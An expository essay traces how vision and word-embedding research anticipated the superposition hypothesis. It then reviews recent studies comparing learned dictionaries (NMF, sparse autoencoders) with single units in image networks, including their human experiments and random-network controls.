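Fong and Vedaldi begin their case against studying filters one at a time with what they call a simple counting argument. A layer usually has far fewer filters than the number of concepts the network may need for a complex scene, so it must represent at least some concepts with combinations of filters, which makes the code at least partly distributed.

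If the network does need that many concepts, it can't use a purely local code, but every filter in a layer could still have one clear meaning. Suppose that each of conv5's 256 filters detects a different part, and that every kind of object has exactly three parts. There are 2,763,520 ways to choose three filters out of 256, so that many kinds of object could each have their own combination. The layer would still have only 256 features, one per filter. The number of things a person can name in a scene is therefore weak evidence of how many separate features a layer needs.

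Elhage and colleagues support their second step in nearly the same way. They suggest that a general-purpose vision model could use a feature for each kind of plant, animal and human-made object, and that these alone seem to outnumber the neurons in any model. They add that this argument is common in neuroscience discussions of grandmother cells, so it was not new in Net2Vec either. Both versions count the features that would be useful to a network without measuring what a network has learned.

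For each filter in Net2Vec, Fong and Vedaldi counted the concepts for which it was the best single detector. About 15% of the filters in conv1 were each the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and at least 30 in classification, compared with averages of 10.7 and 18.6. But in nearly every layer, a substantial share of the filters were not the best for any concept. This would be odd if the layers were badly short of filters. However, a filter can contribute to many concept vectors without being the best detector of anything, and the count covers only Broden's concepts. Fong and Vedaldi suspect that the unselected filters don't help to detect highly distinctive features.

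### Tripling the width of conv5

If concepts share units because a layer is too narrow, widening the layer should let more of them have their own units. Zhou and colleagues ran this experiment in their longer account of Network Dissection, although they were not testing superposition. Other researchers had mostly made networks deeper, and Zhou's group wanted to know how width affects the number of interpretable units.

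A modified AlexNet had no fully connected layers after conv5 and had 768 units in conv5 instead of 256. It averaged each unit's activation map to a single number and computed the scores for the 365 scene types directly from these 768 numbers. A second version also had three times as many units in the earlier convolutional layers, except the first. Both networks came within about half a percentage point of the standard AlexNet's accuracy, but the first had many more unique concept detectors in conv5, and the second had many more in all its convolutional layers. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not add significantly more.

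The initial rise has several possible explanations. The narrow layer may already have represented the extra concepts by combinations of units, in which case widening it only gave them units of their own. Superposition suggests this explanation, which would account for why accuracy barely changed. It also fits the tentative definition of a feature as something that would have its own unit in a large enough network. Alternatively, the narrow layer may not have represented these concepts at all, because they do little to help recognise scenes. The toy model behaves this way when features are dense, keeping the most important ones and dropping the rest.

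The third reading doesn't involve shared units. The experiment widened conv5 and also removed the fully connected layers. Removing those layers makes each class score a weighted sum of conv5's averaged responses, which may push the units towards recognisable objects whatever the width. A layer with three times as many units also has more chances to pass Network Dissection's low threshold of 0.04.

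Zhou and colleagues suggest that the plateau may have occurred because AlexNet has a limited capacity to separate concepts, or because only so many separate concepts help with scene classification. Another possibility is that the added units detected things Broden had no labels for. Some of the added units may also have been redundant, since Casper and colleagues found that doubling a network's width often more than doubled the number of redundant units. The plateau is mild evidence that few concepts lacked their own units just because the layer was narrow, at least among the concepts that Broden labels.

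Fitted vectors could help choose between these readings. If they detected the newly found concepts about as well in the 256-unit layer as in the 768-unit one, the narrow layer must already have contained the information. Even then, those concepts might be combinations of a smaller number of features.

### Composition and superposition

Olah argues in a 2023 note that the term "distributed representation" covers two different strategies. In composition, a layer represents independent features separately and describes an object by combining them. In superposition, it represents more features than it has dimensions. Olah illustrates the difference with the earlier example of four colours and four shapes, in which every unit is either on or off. The example comes from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on local and distributed codes in neuroscience.

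| Code | Units | Units on for one item | Can a weighted sum pick out "red"? | A red circle and a blue square together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16, one per coloured shape | 1 | Yes | Clear |
| Compositional | 8, one per colour and one per shape | 2 | Yes | Same pattern as a blue circle and a red square |
| Dense | 4, with a different on-off pattern for each item | 0 to 4 | Usually not | Usually unreadable |

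Olah argues that the three codes differ in more than how many units they use and how many are on at once. The compositional code saves units by using different features, representing colours and shapes separately instead of coloured shapes. The dense code represents the original 16 coloured shapes with four units, so it is the only one of the three with more features than dimensions.

A pattern used for one strategy is unavailable to the other. Eight on-off units have 2⁸ = 256 patterns. Eight features that can occur in any combination use all of them, leaving none for a ninth. But if at most two features ever occur together, 22 features need only 254 patterns: one for no features, 22 for single features and 231 for pairs. If no two ever occur together, the units can represent 255 features. Even with enough patterns, the next layer may not be able to read them, and Olah notes that retrieving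 features from superposition takes a nonlinearity.

Thorpe's fourth code mixes the strategies. Two units together might mean "green" and another two "square", with each unit helping to represent several colours or several shapes. This works because an object has only one colour and one shape, so many combinations of features never occur, which superposition can exploit.

People credit distributed representations with generalising to new combinations and with holding more features than there are neurons. Olah attributes the first benefit to composition and the second to superposition, and concludes that a network can't have the full benefit of both because composition and superposition compete.

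Composition alone can explain most of the evidence from image classifiers. A network that recognises ski resorts from units for snow, mountains, houses and trees is combining four features, each with its own unit. A class that needs 30 filters may have many parts, or look different from different sides. Conv5's filter for sheep, horses and cows may detect one thing the three labels share, a grazing animal's torso. Zhou and colleagues give two examples from GoogLeNet, a unit for horses and dogs and a unit for white ellipsoids and jets, and describe such units as responding to generalisations of concepts. A jet's body is roughly a white ellipsoid, so the second unit may just detect that shape. Combining units could also help because a layer's axes are merely rotated, which requires neither composition nor superposition.

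A few units are harder to explain this way. Neither the GoogLeNet unit that responds to cat faces and car fronts nor the filter that responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats has an obvious single meaning. These are the vision findings that most suggest superposition. But training can produce polysemantic units for other reasons, so a few of them can't show that a layer has more features than dimensions.

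### Rarity and overlap in the vision studies

Vision researchers knew that most concepts are rare, but they treated this as a nuisance. Fong and Vedaldi gave extra weight in training to the rare positions that show a concept, but they didn't suggest that rarity could let concepts share units with little interference. Network Dissection also made every unit sparse by keeping only its top 0.5% of responses, but this sparsity came from its measurement rule, which was the same for all units.

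In the superposition argument, rarity sets the limit on how many features a layer can hold. Elhage and colleagues adapt a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists of numbers from a few measurements. If each of n features is active with probability p, the number of dimensions m must be at least some constant times

n · p · log(1/p)

Reducing p from 10% to 0.1% makes p · log(1/p) about 33 times smaller, so the same layer could hold up to about 33 times as many features. "Toy Models of Superposition" cautions that the connection between this calculation and its toy model is not entirely straightforward.

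They also use rarity to explain why the share of polysemantic units in InceptionV1, an image network, rises with depth. Later layers detect higher-level features such as floppy ears, which are less common than edges, so by their argument more features should share units there. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after the observation, and other properties of a network also change with depth.

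Interference was also missing, although Fong and Vedaldi computed the cosines that would describe it. To compare networks, they put the concept vectors in a matrix W with one row per concept, scaled each row to length 1, and multiplied W by its transpose, which gave the cosine between every pair of concept vectors. They interpreted high cosines as similarity of meaning, and found that the vectors for classification matched the relationships in WordNet and word2vec, two standard sources on word meaning, better than the vectors for segmentation did. In the superposition argument, the same cosines measure how much one active feature disturbs the reading of another.

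Elhage and colleagues define superposition by a matrix of this kind. If the matrix of dot products between all the feature directions has no inverse, the features are in superposition. Fong and Vedaldi compared 501 concepts, and conv5 has only 256 filters, so their matrix for that layer can't have an inverse, whatever AlexNet had learned. The compositional code for coloured shapes would also count as superposition if someone fitted 24 vectors to its eight units, one for each colour, shape and coloured shape. The definition is only informative when applied to the network's own features, and labels chosen by people don't tell us what those are.

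The goal of the vision work may partly explain these gaps. Zhou and colleagues wrote about "disentangled" representations, in which each variable stands for one meaningful factor. They expected the inner layers to be partly nonlocal, because earlier studies had often matched a concept to several units, but they measured only how well single units matched single concepts. Bricken and colleagues note that disentanglement research typically looks for as many factors as there are dimensions, while superposition implies more factors than dimensions. A researcher hoping for one concept per unit has little reason to ask how many extra directions a layer could hold.

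### Sparse sums of word senses

Researchers outside image classification had come much closer to the complete argument. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of its meaning in a sentence. "Tie", for example, can be a piece of clothing or a drawn match. They argue that its vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had, and that the weights are the senses' shares of all uses. If three quarters of the uses of "tie" meant clothing and one quarter meant a match, then

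**v**(tie) ≈ 0.75 **v**(clothing sense) + 0.25 **v**(match sense)

They derived this from a simplified model of how text arises and tested it with artificial ambiguous words. They made each one by replacing two unrelated words with a single new word throughout the text, then compared the new word's vector with the predicted sum. For GloVe, a common type of embedding, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with either 10 or 1,000 pairs, and 0.77 with 30,000.

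Knowing that a vector is a sum does not reveal its terms, because there are infinitely many ways to write it as one. Arora and colleagues solved this by fitting all the words together. They looked for a list of directions **A**ⱼ, which they called atoms, such that every word vector satisfies

**v** ≈ Σⱼ αⱼ**A**ⱼ, with at most k of the αⱼ different from zero

There are far fewer atoms than words, so words share them. For instance, "tie", "shoe" and "jacket" can all use an atom for clothing. The dictionary had about 2,000 atoms, while word embeddings usually have only a few hundred dimensions. This is sparse dictionary learning with more directions than dimensions and no labels, done seven years before the sparse autoencoders of Cunningham and colleagues.

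Arora and colleagues also note that if k is 1, each vector belongs to a single atom and the method becomes ordinary clustering. The clusters that Wang and colleagues found in VGG-16 in 2015 were therefore close to a special case of dictionary learning. Finding them required no part labels, but each activation vector could belong to only one cluster. The vector for a red wheel would have to be grouped either with wheels or with red things, whereas a sum of atoms could include one for each.

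The senses of a word share one vector because they share a spelling in the training text, but they normally occur in different sentences. An image can contain a dog and a wheel at once, and later layers have to detect both. The results on word senses therefore support the claims that a vector can be a sparse sum and that its parts can be recovered without labels, but they do not show how a network handles interference while it computes.

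### Sparse coding of faces and captions

Goh (2016), in *Decoding The Thought Vector*, applies the idea to image networks in which one part compresses an input into a short vector and another turns that vector into an output. Researchers already knew that some directions in such vectors have meanings. For example, averaging the vectors of smiling faces gives a direction that adds a smile to another face. Goh proposes, under the heading "Ideas in Sparse Superposition", that the entire vector is a sum of such directions.

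Goh's post contains most of the argument's steps, including the point that a vector can hold far more directions than it has dimensions if only a few are present at a time. Goh compares this to labeling each picture with a few tags from a long list. K-SVD, a dictionary-learning algorithm, can then recover the list.

Goh tried this on a network that compresses and reconstructs photographs of celebrities' faces. The resulting directions corresponded to lighting, facial hair, sunglasses, expression and the angle of the head, and adding them to other faces changed those faces accordingly. Goh also used the directions to search the training pictures for people in sunglasses or faces lit from the front.

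The second network, NeuralTalk2, writes captions for photographs, using an image network related to VGG-16. Its caption for a picture of a keyboard and Lego figures left out the figures. The dictionary split the picture's vector into directions for "keyboard" and "skateboarder". The image part had therefore encoded the figures, though as a skateboarder, and the language part had omitted them. This example shows well what a dictionary can add to a caption, but the post presents only selected examples and doesn't compare the dictionary's directions with single units or random directions. Goh also leaves open whether the sparse structure comes from the data or from the network's design, and whether it is only an approximation.

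For sparse coding, Arora and colleagues cite the neuroscientists Olshausen and Field, who ask in the title of their 1997 paper whether the primary visual cortex uses sparse coding with an "overcomplete basis set", one with more patterns than dimensions.

### Who cited whom

The reference lists show which parts of this history the later papers acknowledged.

| Earlier work | *Zoom In* (2020) | *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) |
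|---|---|---|
| Object detectors in scene networks (2014) | Cited | Cited |
| Network Dissection (2017) | Cited | Cited |
| Morcos and colleagues (2018) | Cited | Cited |
| Szegedy and colleagues (2013) | Not cited | Not cited |
| Agrawal and colleagues (2014) | Not cited | Not cited |
| Net2Vec (2018) | Not cited | Not cited |
| Olshausen and Field (1997) | Not cited | Cited |
| Arora and colleagues (2016) | Not cited | Not cited |
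| Goh (2016) | Not cited | Not cited |

Both papers cite the vision studies that found meaningful single units, as well as Morcos and colleagues as sceptics about such units, but neither cites the studies that had argued for combinations of units. Elhage and colleagues say that the superposition hypothesis arose to explain polysemantic units, for which they cite *Feature Visualization*. By this account, vision research mainly contributed step 6, not the fitted vectors or the counting argument.

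However, reference lists are an incomplete record of influence. Goh co-wrote *Zoom In*, so the 2016 ideas could easily have reached that work without a citation. Olah and colleagues also thank Olshausen and state step 4 in a note. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces the modern discussion of polysemantic units back to Szegedy and colleagues and later vision studies.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues acknowledged earlier work more fully, describing their own as part of a longer tradition. They credited Arora and colleagues, among others, with using sparse coding to find linear structure in word embeddings, and Subramanian and colleagues with applying a sparse autoencoder to word embeddings.

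### Rediscovery or a new argument

Language-model researchers arguably rediscovered earlier work. By 2018, other researchers had published the counting argument, the fitted directions and the shared filters. Sparse dictionaries of word vectors and face vectors had appeared in 2016. *Toy Models of Superposition* does not cite most of this work, so its readers might think that vision researchers had studied only single units.

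The main defence of the later researchers is that they claimed less novelty than this suggests. Elhage and colleagues write that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea" and relate it to compressed sensing and to theories of neural codes. They present their contribution as directly demonstrating superposition in networks whose true features they knew, and explaining when it occurs. In his note, Olah likewise makes no claim of novelty, acknowledges that important earlier work may be missing, and asks readers for references.

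Bricken and colleagues also argue that the distinction from disentanglement is substantive. If a network has more useful features than dimensions, limiting each dimension to one feature means discarding some features, which should hurt performance. They report that an activation function designed to make units in language models easier to interpret seems to have done so for some units but made others harder to interpret. This might well happen if a network benefits from storing many features, but it doesn't show that the features outnumber the units.

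The claim that superposition research rediscovered earlier work is strongest for its method. Arora and colleagues and Goh had both used sparse dictionaries to recover meaningful directions without labels, and Goh had explained why sparsity allows more of them. The claim is much weaker for Net2Vec and the other classifier studies, which showed that combinations of units often detect concepts better than single units do. These studies did not explain how a layer could represent more features than it has dimensions, or why training would favour this.

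## Learned dictionaries compared with single units in image networks

The classifier studies needed labels to find a good direction. A dictionary learned without labels provides a different test of the units. If concepts lie along combinations of units, people should find the directions in a good dictionary easier to understand than the units. Researchers have compared the two in image networks since 2023, and the dictionary directions have been easier to understand. It is less clear how much of this difference comes from what the network learned.

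### Fitting a dictionary without labels

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) starts from a matrix A with one row per image and one column per unit. It looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

A ≈ ZDᵀ, with no negative numbers in Z or D

Each column of D is a dictionary direction, and each row of Z lists how much of each direction one image contains. The method needs non-negative activations, so researchers apply it after a ReLU.

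In the two-unit layer with dogs and wheels, for example, NMF could find the directions (1, 1) and (3, 1).

| Photograph | Activation vector | Amount of (1, 1) | Amount of (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Dog only | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| Wheel only | (3, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and wheel | (4, 2) | 1 | 1 |

These two directions rebuild all four activation vectors exactly, and the amount of (3, 1) detects wheels perfectly without any labels. But no cutoff on the amount of (1, 1) picks out the dogs. A concept vector fitted to dog labels could pick them out easily, because it only has to separate dog pictures from the others. A dictionary has to reconstruct the whole activation vector, and a person names its directions afterwards, if they can. The units' own axes would also rebuild these four vectors exactly, so a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary has found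 the layer's concepts.

A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activations from a few directions, but its directions can have negative entries. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, prefer NMF partly because negative entries let an autoencoder learn directions that no activation vector could have after a ReLU. They also consider NMF more stable. However, a wheel in the example lowers unit 2, and NMF cannot represent that change as a direction of its own because it does not allow negative entries.

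Most of the recent autoencoders for images work on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute an activation vector for each. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains autoencoders on randomly sampled patch vectors from networks including CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. Other researchers use one vector for the whole image, which doesn't indicate where in the image a concept appears.

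### Units and matched directions

Colin and colleagues took 80 units each from ResNet50 and VGG16 and gave every unit a partner from a dictionary.

1. Find the 300 images that activate the unit most strongly.
2. Use NMF to learn ten directions from the whole layer's activations on these images.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest of the ten.

The researchers avoided choosing a direction at random, which might have selected noise, or choosing the one most important to the network's decisions, which would have favoured the dictionary. The directions paired with the units were about as important to the class scores as the units themselves in ResNet50, and slightly more important in VGG16.

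Of the 481 people recruited online for three experiments, 392 passed the checks on attention and completion. In each trial, a participant saw nine images on the right that strongly activated a unit or direction, nine contrasting images on the left, and two new images in the middle. The participant then chose the new image that shared a visual pattern with those on the right. Each participant did 40 trials, either all with units or all with dictionary directions.

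People can sometimes solve such a trial without seeing the pattern. If the images on the left are all monkeys and one of the new images is a monkey, the other must be correct. For the second experiment, Colin and colleagues therefore chose contrasting images from the same ImageNet categories as the images on the right, or from broader categories when they couldn't find enough. They used the same control for VGG16 in the third experiment.

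| Network | Control for category | Correct with dictionary directions | Correct with single units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 81.5% | 77.1% |

All three differences are statistically significant. In ResNet50, the gap grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points with the control, so guessing by category had probably helped the units more than the directions. Some of this change could be due to chance, since different people took part. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and judged that the control had only partly worked.

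*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people score on this task by guessing. It repeated the task without the category control and replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants scored 60.0% on ResNet50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, instead of the expected 50%. The guessing level differs by 6.4 points between the two networks, more than the gap between units and directions in two of the three experiments above. The experiment tested only single units, so the guessing level for dictionary directions is unknown.

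The choice of images may also have favoured the dictionary. Both conditions drew on the same 2,900 images per unit: the 2,500 that activated the unit most and the 400 that activated it least. The images for a dictionary direction were therefore selected twice, first by the unit and then by the direction, while the images for the unit were selected only once. Selecting twice could make a set of images look more alike even if the direction were arbitrary. The experiments did not rank the same 2,900 images along a random direction, which would have shown how much this matters.

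### Depth and alignment with the units

People did better on dictionary directions from deeper layers, with a correlation between depth and score of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For single units the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of dictionaries grows with depth. With only 80 units, however, chance could explain the difference between 0.38 and 0.24 in VGG16, so the growth with depth is much less certain than the overall advantage.

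They also measured how close each dictionary direction lies to a single unit. For a direction **d** in a layer with p units, let s be the sum of its weights divided by its length. Then

axis alignment = (√p − s) / (√p − 1)

A direction consisting of one unit has s = 1 and scores 1, while a direction spread evenly over all the units has s = √p and scores 0. The average score was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer of 256 units, a direction spread evenly over 100 of them would score 0.40, and one spread over 86 would score 0.45. The typical direction therefore involves many units in both networks, and the difference between the networks is statistically significant but small.

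This difference may explain why people scored significantly higher on ResNet50 than on VGG16 with dictionary directions but not with single units. Comparing networks by their units alone can therefore underrate a network just because its concepts lie further from its axes.

Colin and colleagues first described the lower alignment as greater superposition in ResNet50. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) write more cautiously of "potentially more superposed representations". The caution is justified, because rotating the concepts away from the axes would by itself lower the alignment.

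The size of the dictionaries is a bigger obstacle. Each had only ten directions, while every layer in the study has at least 64 units. If people understand ten directions better than units, that is evidence that the units are not the best axes, but it doesn't show that a layer represents more features than it has units. Each dictionary also described only 300 images chosen using one unit, and nobody combined a layer's dictionaries to count the distinct directions. Colin and colleagues leave dictionaries for whole layers to future work.

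### Clusters against five kinds of baseline

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, had made a similar comparison using a formula instead of human judges. They scored a direction by the average similarity of the five images that activate it most, as measured with another image network. This measure predicted human answers from an earlier experiment moderately well for early layers and less well for later ones, so they concentrated on an early layer with 256 units in a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10.

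Their directions were the centres of K-means clusters, as in the 2015 study of vehicle parts. They compared these with single units and with directions found by NMF, principal and independent component analysis, and a sparse autoencoder. The clusters scored highest, and the autoencoder also scored higher than single units. But K-means groups images with similar activations, and the score is higher for directions whose top images are similar, so the comparison favours the clusters.

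A second test reduces this problem. Klindt and colleagues had a program do the task with two new images, and made it harder by excluding the images with the most extreme activations. The clusters remained more predictable than the units at every level of difficulty. This is better evidence than the similarity of the top images because it covers more of what a direction responds to.

The number of clusters made no difference to the score. Directions from 128 clusters, half the number of units, were as interpretable as those from 512. Klindt and colleagues see their results as consistent with superposition, but the gain doesn't require more directions than units.

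They also added the responses of two units at a time. Most pairs were less interpretable than the more interpretable unit alone, though a good fraction were more interpretable. Pairing helped least when a unit was already easy to interpret. This is what one would expect if some concepts have a dedicated unit and others are spread over several.

### Sparse autoencoders on vision transformers

The dictionaries in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* are large enough to capture superposition, with 7,680 directions for 768 units in five of the six vision transformers tested. The study compares these networks with each other, using 13,400 responses from 377 people, but it has no single-unit condition. In one task, participants studied the images that most strongly activated a direction, then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. Scores are scaled so that chance is 50.

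| Network | Training | Score for clicks |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | Labelled images | 80.3 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 |

People can evidently learn what many of these directions respond to well enough to predict it on new images. In a second task, participants described directions in words and rated their own confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, the network with the lowest score for clicks. So asking raters only whether they see a pattern in the top images may be unreliable, as it was in the BERT study.

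Other studies rely on automatic scores. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) notes that good reconstruction and sparsity are weak evidence that the directions are interpretable. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores how similar a direction's top images are, and checks the score with 1,000 questions to online workers. The workers agreed with the score 55.7% of the time when two sets of images had nearly equal scores, and 93.5% of the time when the scores were far apart. This validates the score as a measure of how similar the top images are, but those images are only part of what a direction responds to.

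Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the score that Cunningham and colleagues had used for language models. They divided each image into a grid of 16 squares and used a program to caption each square. A language model then used the captions to describe a direction and predict its responses. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and image collection, the average correlation between predicted and actual responses ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, even though every autoencoder explained at least 89% of the variation in the activations. The score did not correlate strongly with the similarity of top images.

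Directions with low scores may still be meaningful, because captions leave out much of what is in an image. Many of these autoencoders were barely sparse. The standard type used about half of its directions for every patch, far more than the few active features assumed in the superposition argument. The sparsest type used under 1% and scored highest in six of the nine combinations of network and image collection. Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions to check the scoring, and the score for one autoencoder fell from 0.35 to about zero. A check with people had only 16 participants and covered only two directions.

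### Dictionaries for untrained networks

The 2013 comparison of units with random directions did not include an untrained network as a control, and a dictionary study without one has the same weakness. Similar pictures form clusters even in a network with random weights, and a method for finding recurring patterns will find those clusters too.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders trained on ordinary language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with autoencoders trained on copies whose weights had been replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model described what activated each direction the autoencoders learned, then used the description to predict whether new examples would activate it. In the largest model, the scores for these predictions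 overlapped between the trained and random versions. When Heap and colleagues fed a trained model random noise in place of word embeddings, the score dropped to near chance, so the test can produce low scores when the input has no structure.

One possible explanation is that the structure comes from the input. Suppose an input **x** is a sparse sum of directions, **x** = D**z**, where only a few entries of **z** are not zero. A layer with random weights W turns it into

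W**x** = (WD)**z**

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of **z** are active. A dictionary fitted to the layer's output could therefore recover features that were already in the data. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks with a nonlinearity make their inputs look sparser than they were.

Klindt and colleagues had already repeated their analysis on an untrained image network as a control, and the clusters were more interpretable than the units there too. This gap alone is therefore not evidence that training placed concepts along combinations of units. Colin and colleagues did not test untrained copies of ResNet50 or VGG16, so some of the gap they found may also not come from training.

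The best reply is that training changes what the directions respond to, even where it doesn't change the average score. In the untrained image network, colour best predicted which images would activate a direction. After training, the image's class was a better predictor. Heap and colleagues found a similar shift in language models. Directions from random models mostly responded to one or a few words at every depth, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers. They stress that autoencoders may well capture something extra in trained models, but they object to treating a high average score as proof of it.

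The scores of trained and random models also do not always overlap. Random models scored clearly lower among the smallest models Heap and colleagues tested, and Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. These points support dictionaries as a method, but an average interpretability score shows little without an untrained network for comparison.

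### Dictionaries with random parts

Researchers can use an untrained network to test whether the patterns come from the network's training, or they can keep the trained network and randomise the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly with language models. In one version, training could move each dictionary direction no more than 37 degrees from a random starting point. These directions scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder, and worked equally well for editing the model's answers.

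This is less damaging than it sounds. A direction 37 degrees from its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in a layer of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The restriction also applied only to the weights that rebuild the activations. The interpretability score depends on the weights that determine when a direction is active, and those were trained without the restriction. When Korznikov and colleagues froze these weights at random values instead, only about 30% of the directions scored above 0.7. Ordinary autoencoders also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detecting known concepts and in 20 of 30 on editing.

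Their brief check on an image network compared trained autoencoders for four layers of CLIP with random ones, using images from across each direction's range of activation rather than only the top ones. Some trained directions were clearer in two of the layers. In the other two, many remained ambiguous, and the difference from the random autoencoders was not always sharp. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports a clearer difference in reconstruction. Its trained autoencoders rebuilt the activations of vision networks better, and with fewer active directions, than autoencoders with random directions.

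### Which controls are adequate

Heap and colleagues want randomised networks to become a routine baseline. Korznikov and colleagues offer their frozen dictionaries as a minimal check, which addresses a different objection.

| Control | Objection it answers | Used on image networks by |
|---|---|---|
| Single units, with images chosen in the same way | The units would have done as well | Klindt and colleagues; partly Colin and colleagues |
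| The same method on an untrained network | The patterns come from the images | Klindt and colleagues |
| Random directions or a partly random dictionary | Any large set of directions would do | Korznikov and colleagues; *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* |
| Uninformative example images | People can guess the answer | *Capability ≠ Interpretability* |
| Shuffled captions | The automatic score is high for any direction | Chiaburu and colleagues |

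To show that training has placed concepts along learned directions, a study needs at least the first three controls, all with the same images and score. If people do the scoring, it also needs the fourth. The untrained copy should have weights of the same overall size as the trained network's. Heap and colleagues found that models with matched random weights resembled trained ones more closely than models at the start of training did, so a network at the start of training is too weak a control. For ResNet50 and VGG16, researchers would have to repeat the human experiments with directions from untrained copies with matched weights and with random directions ranked over the same images.
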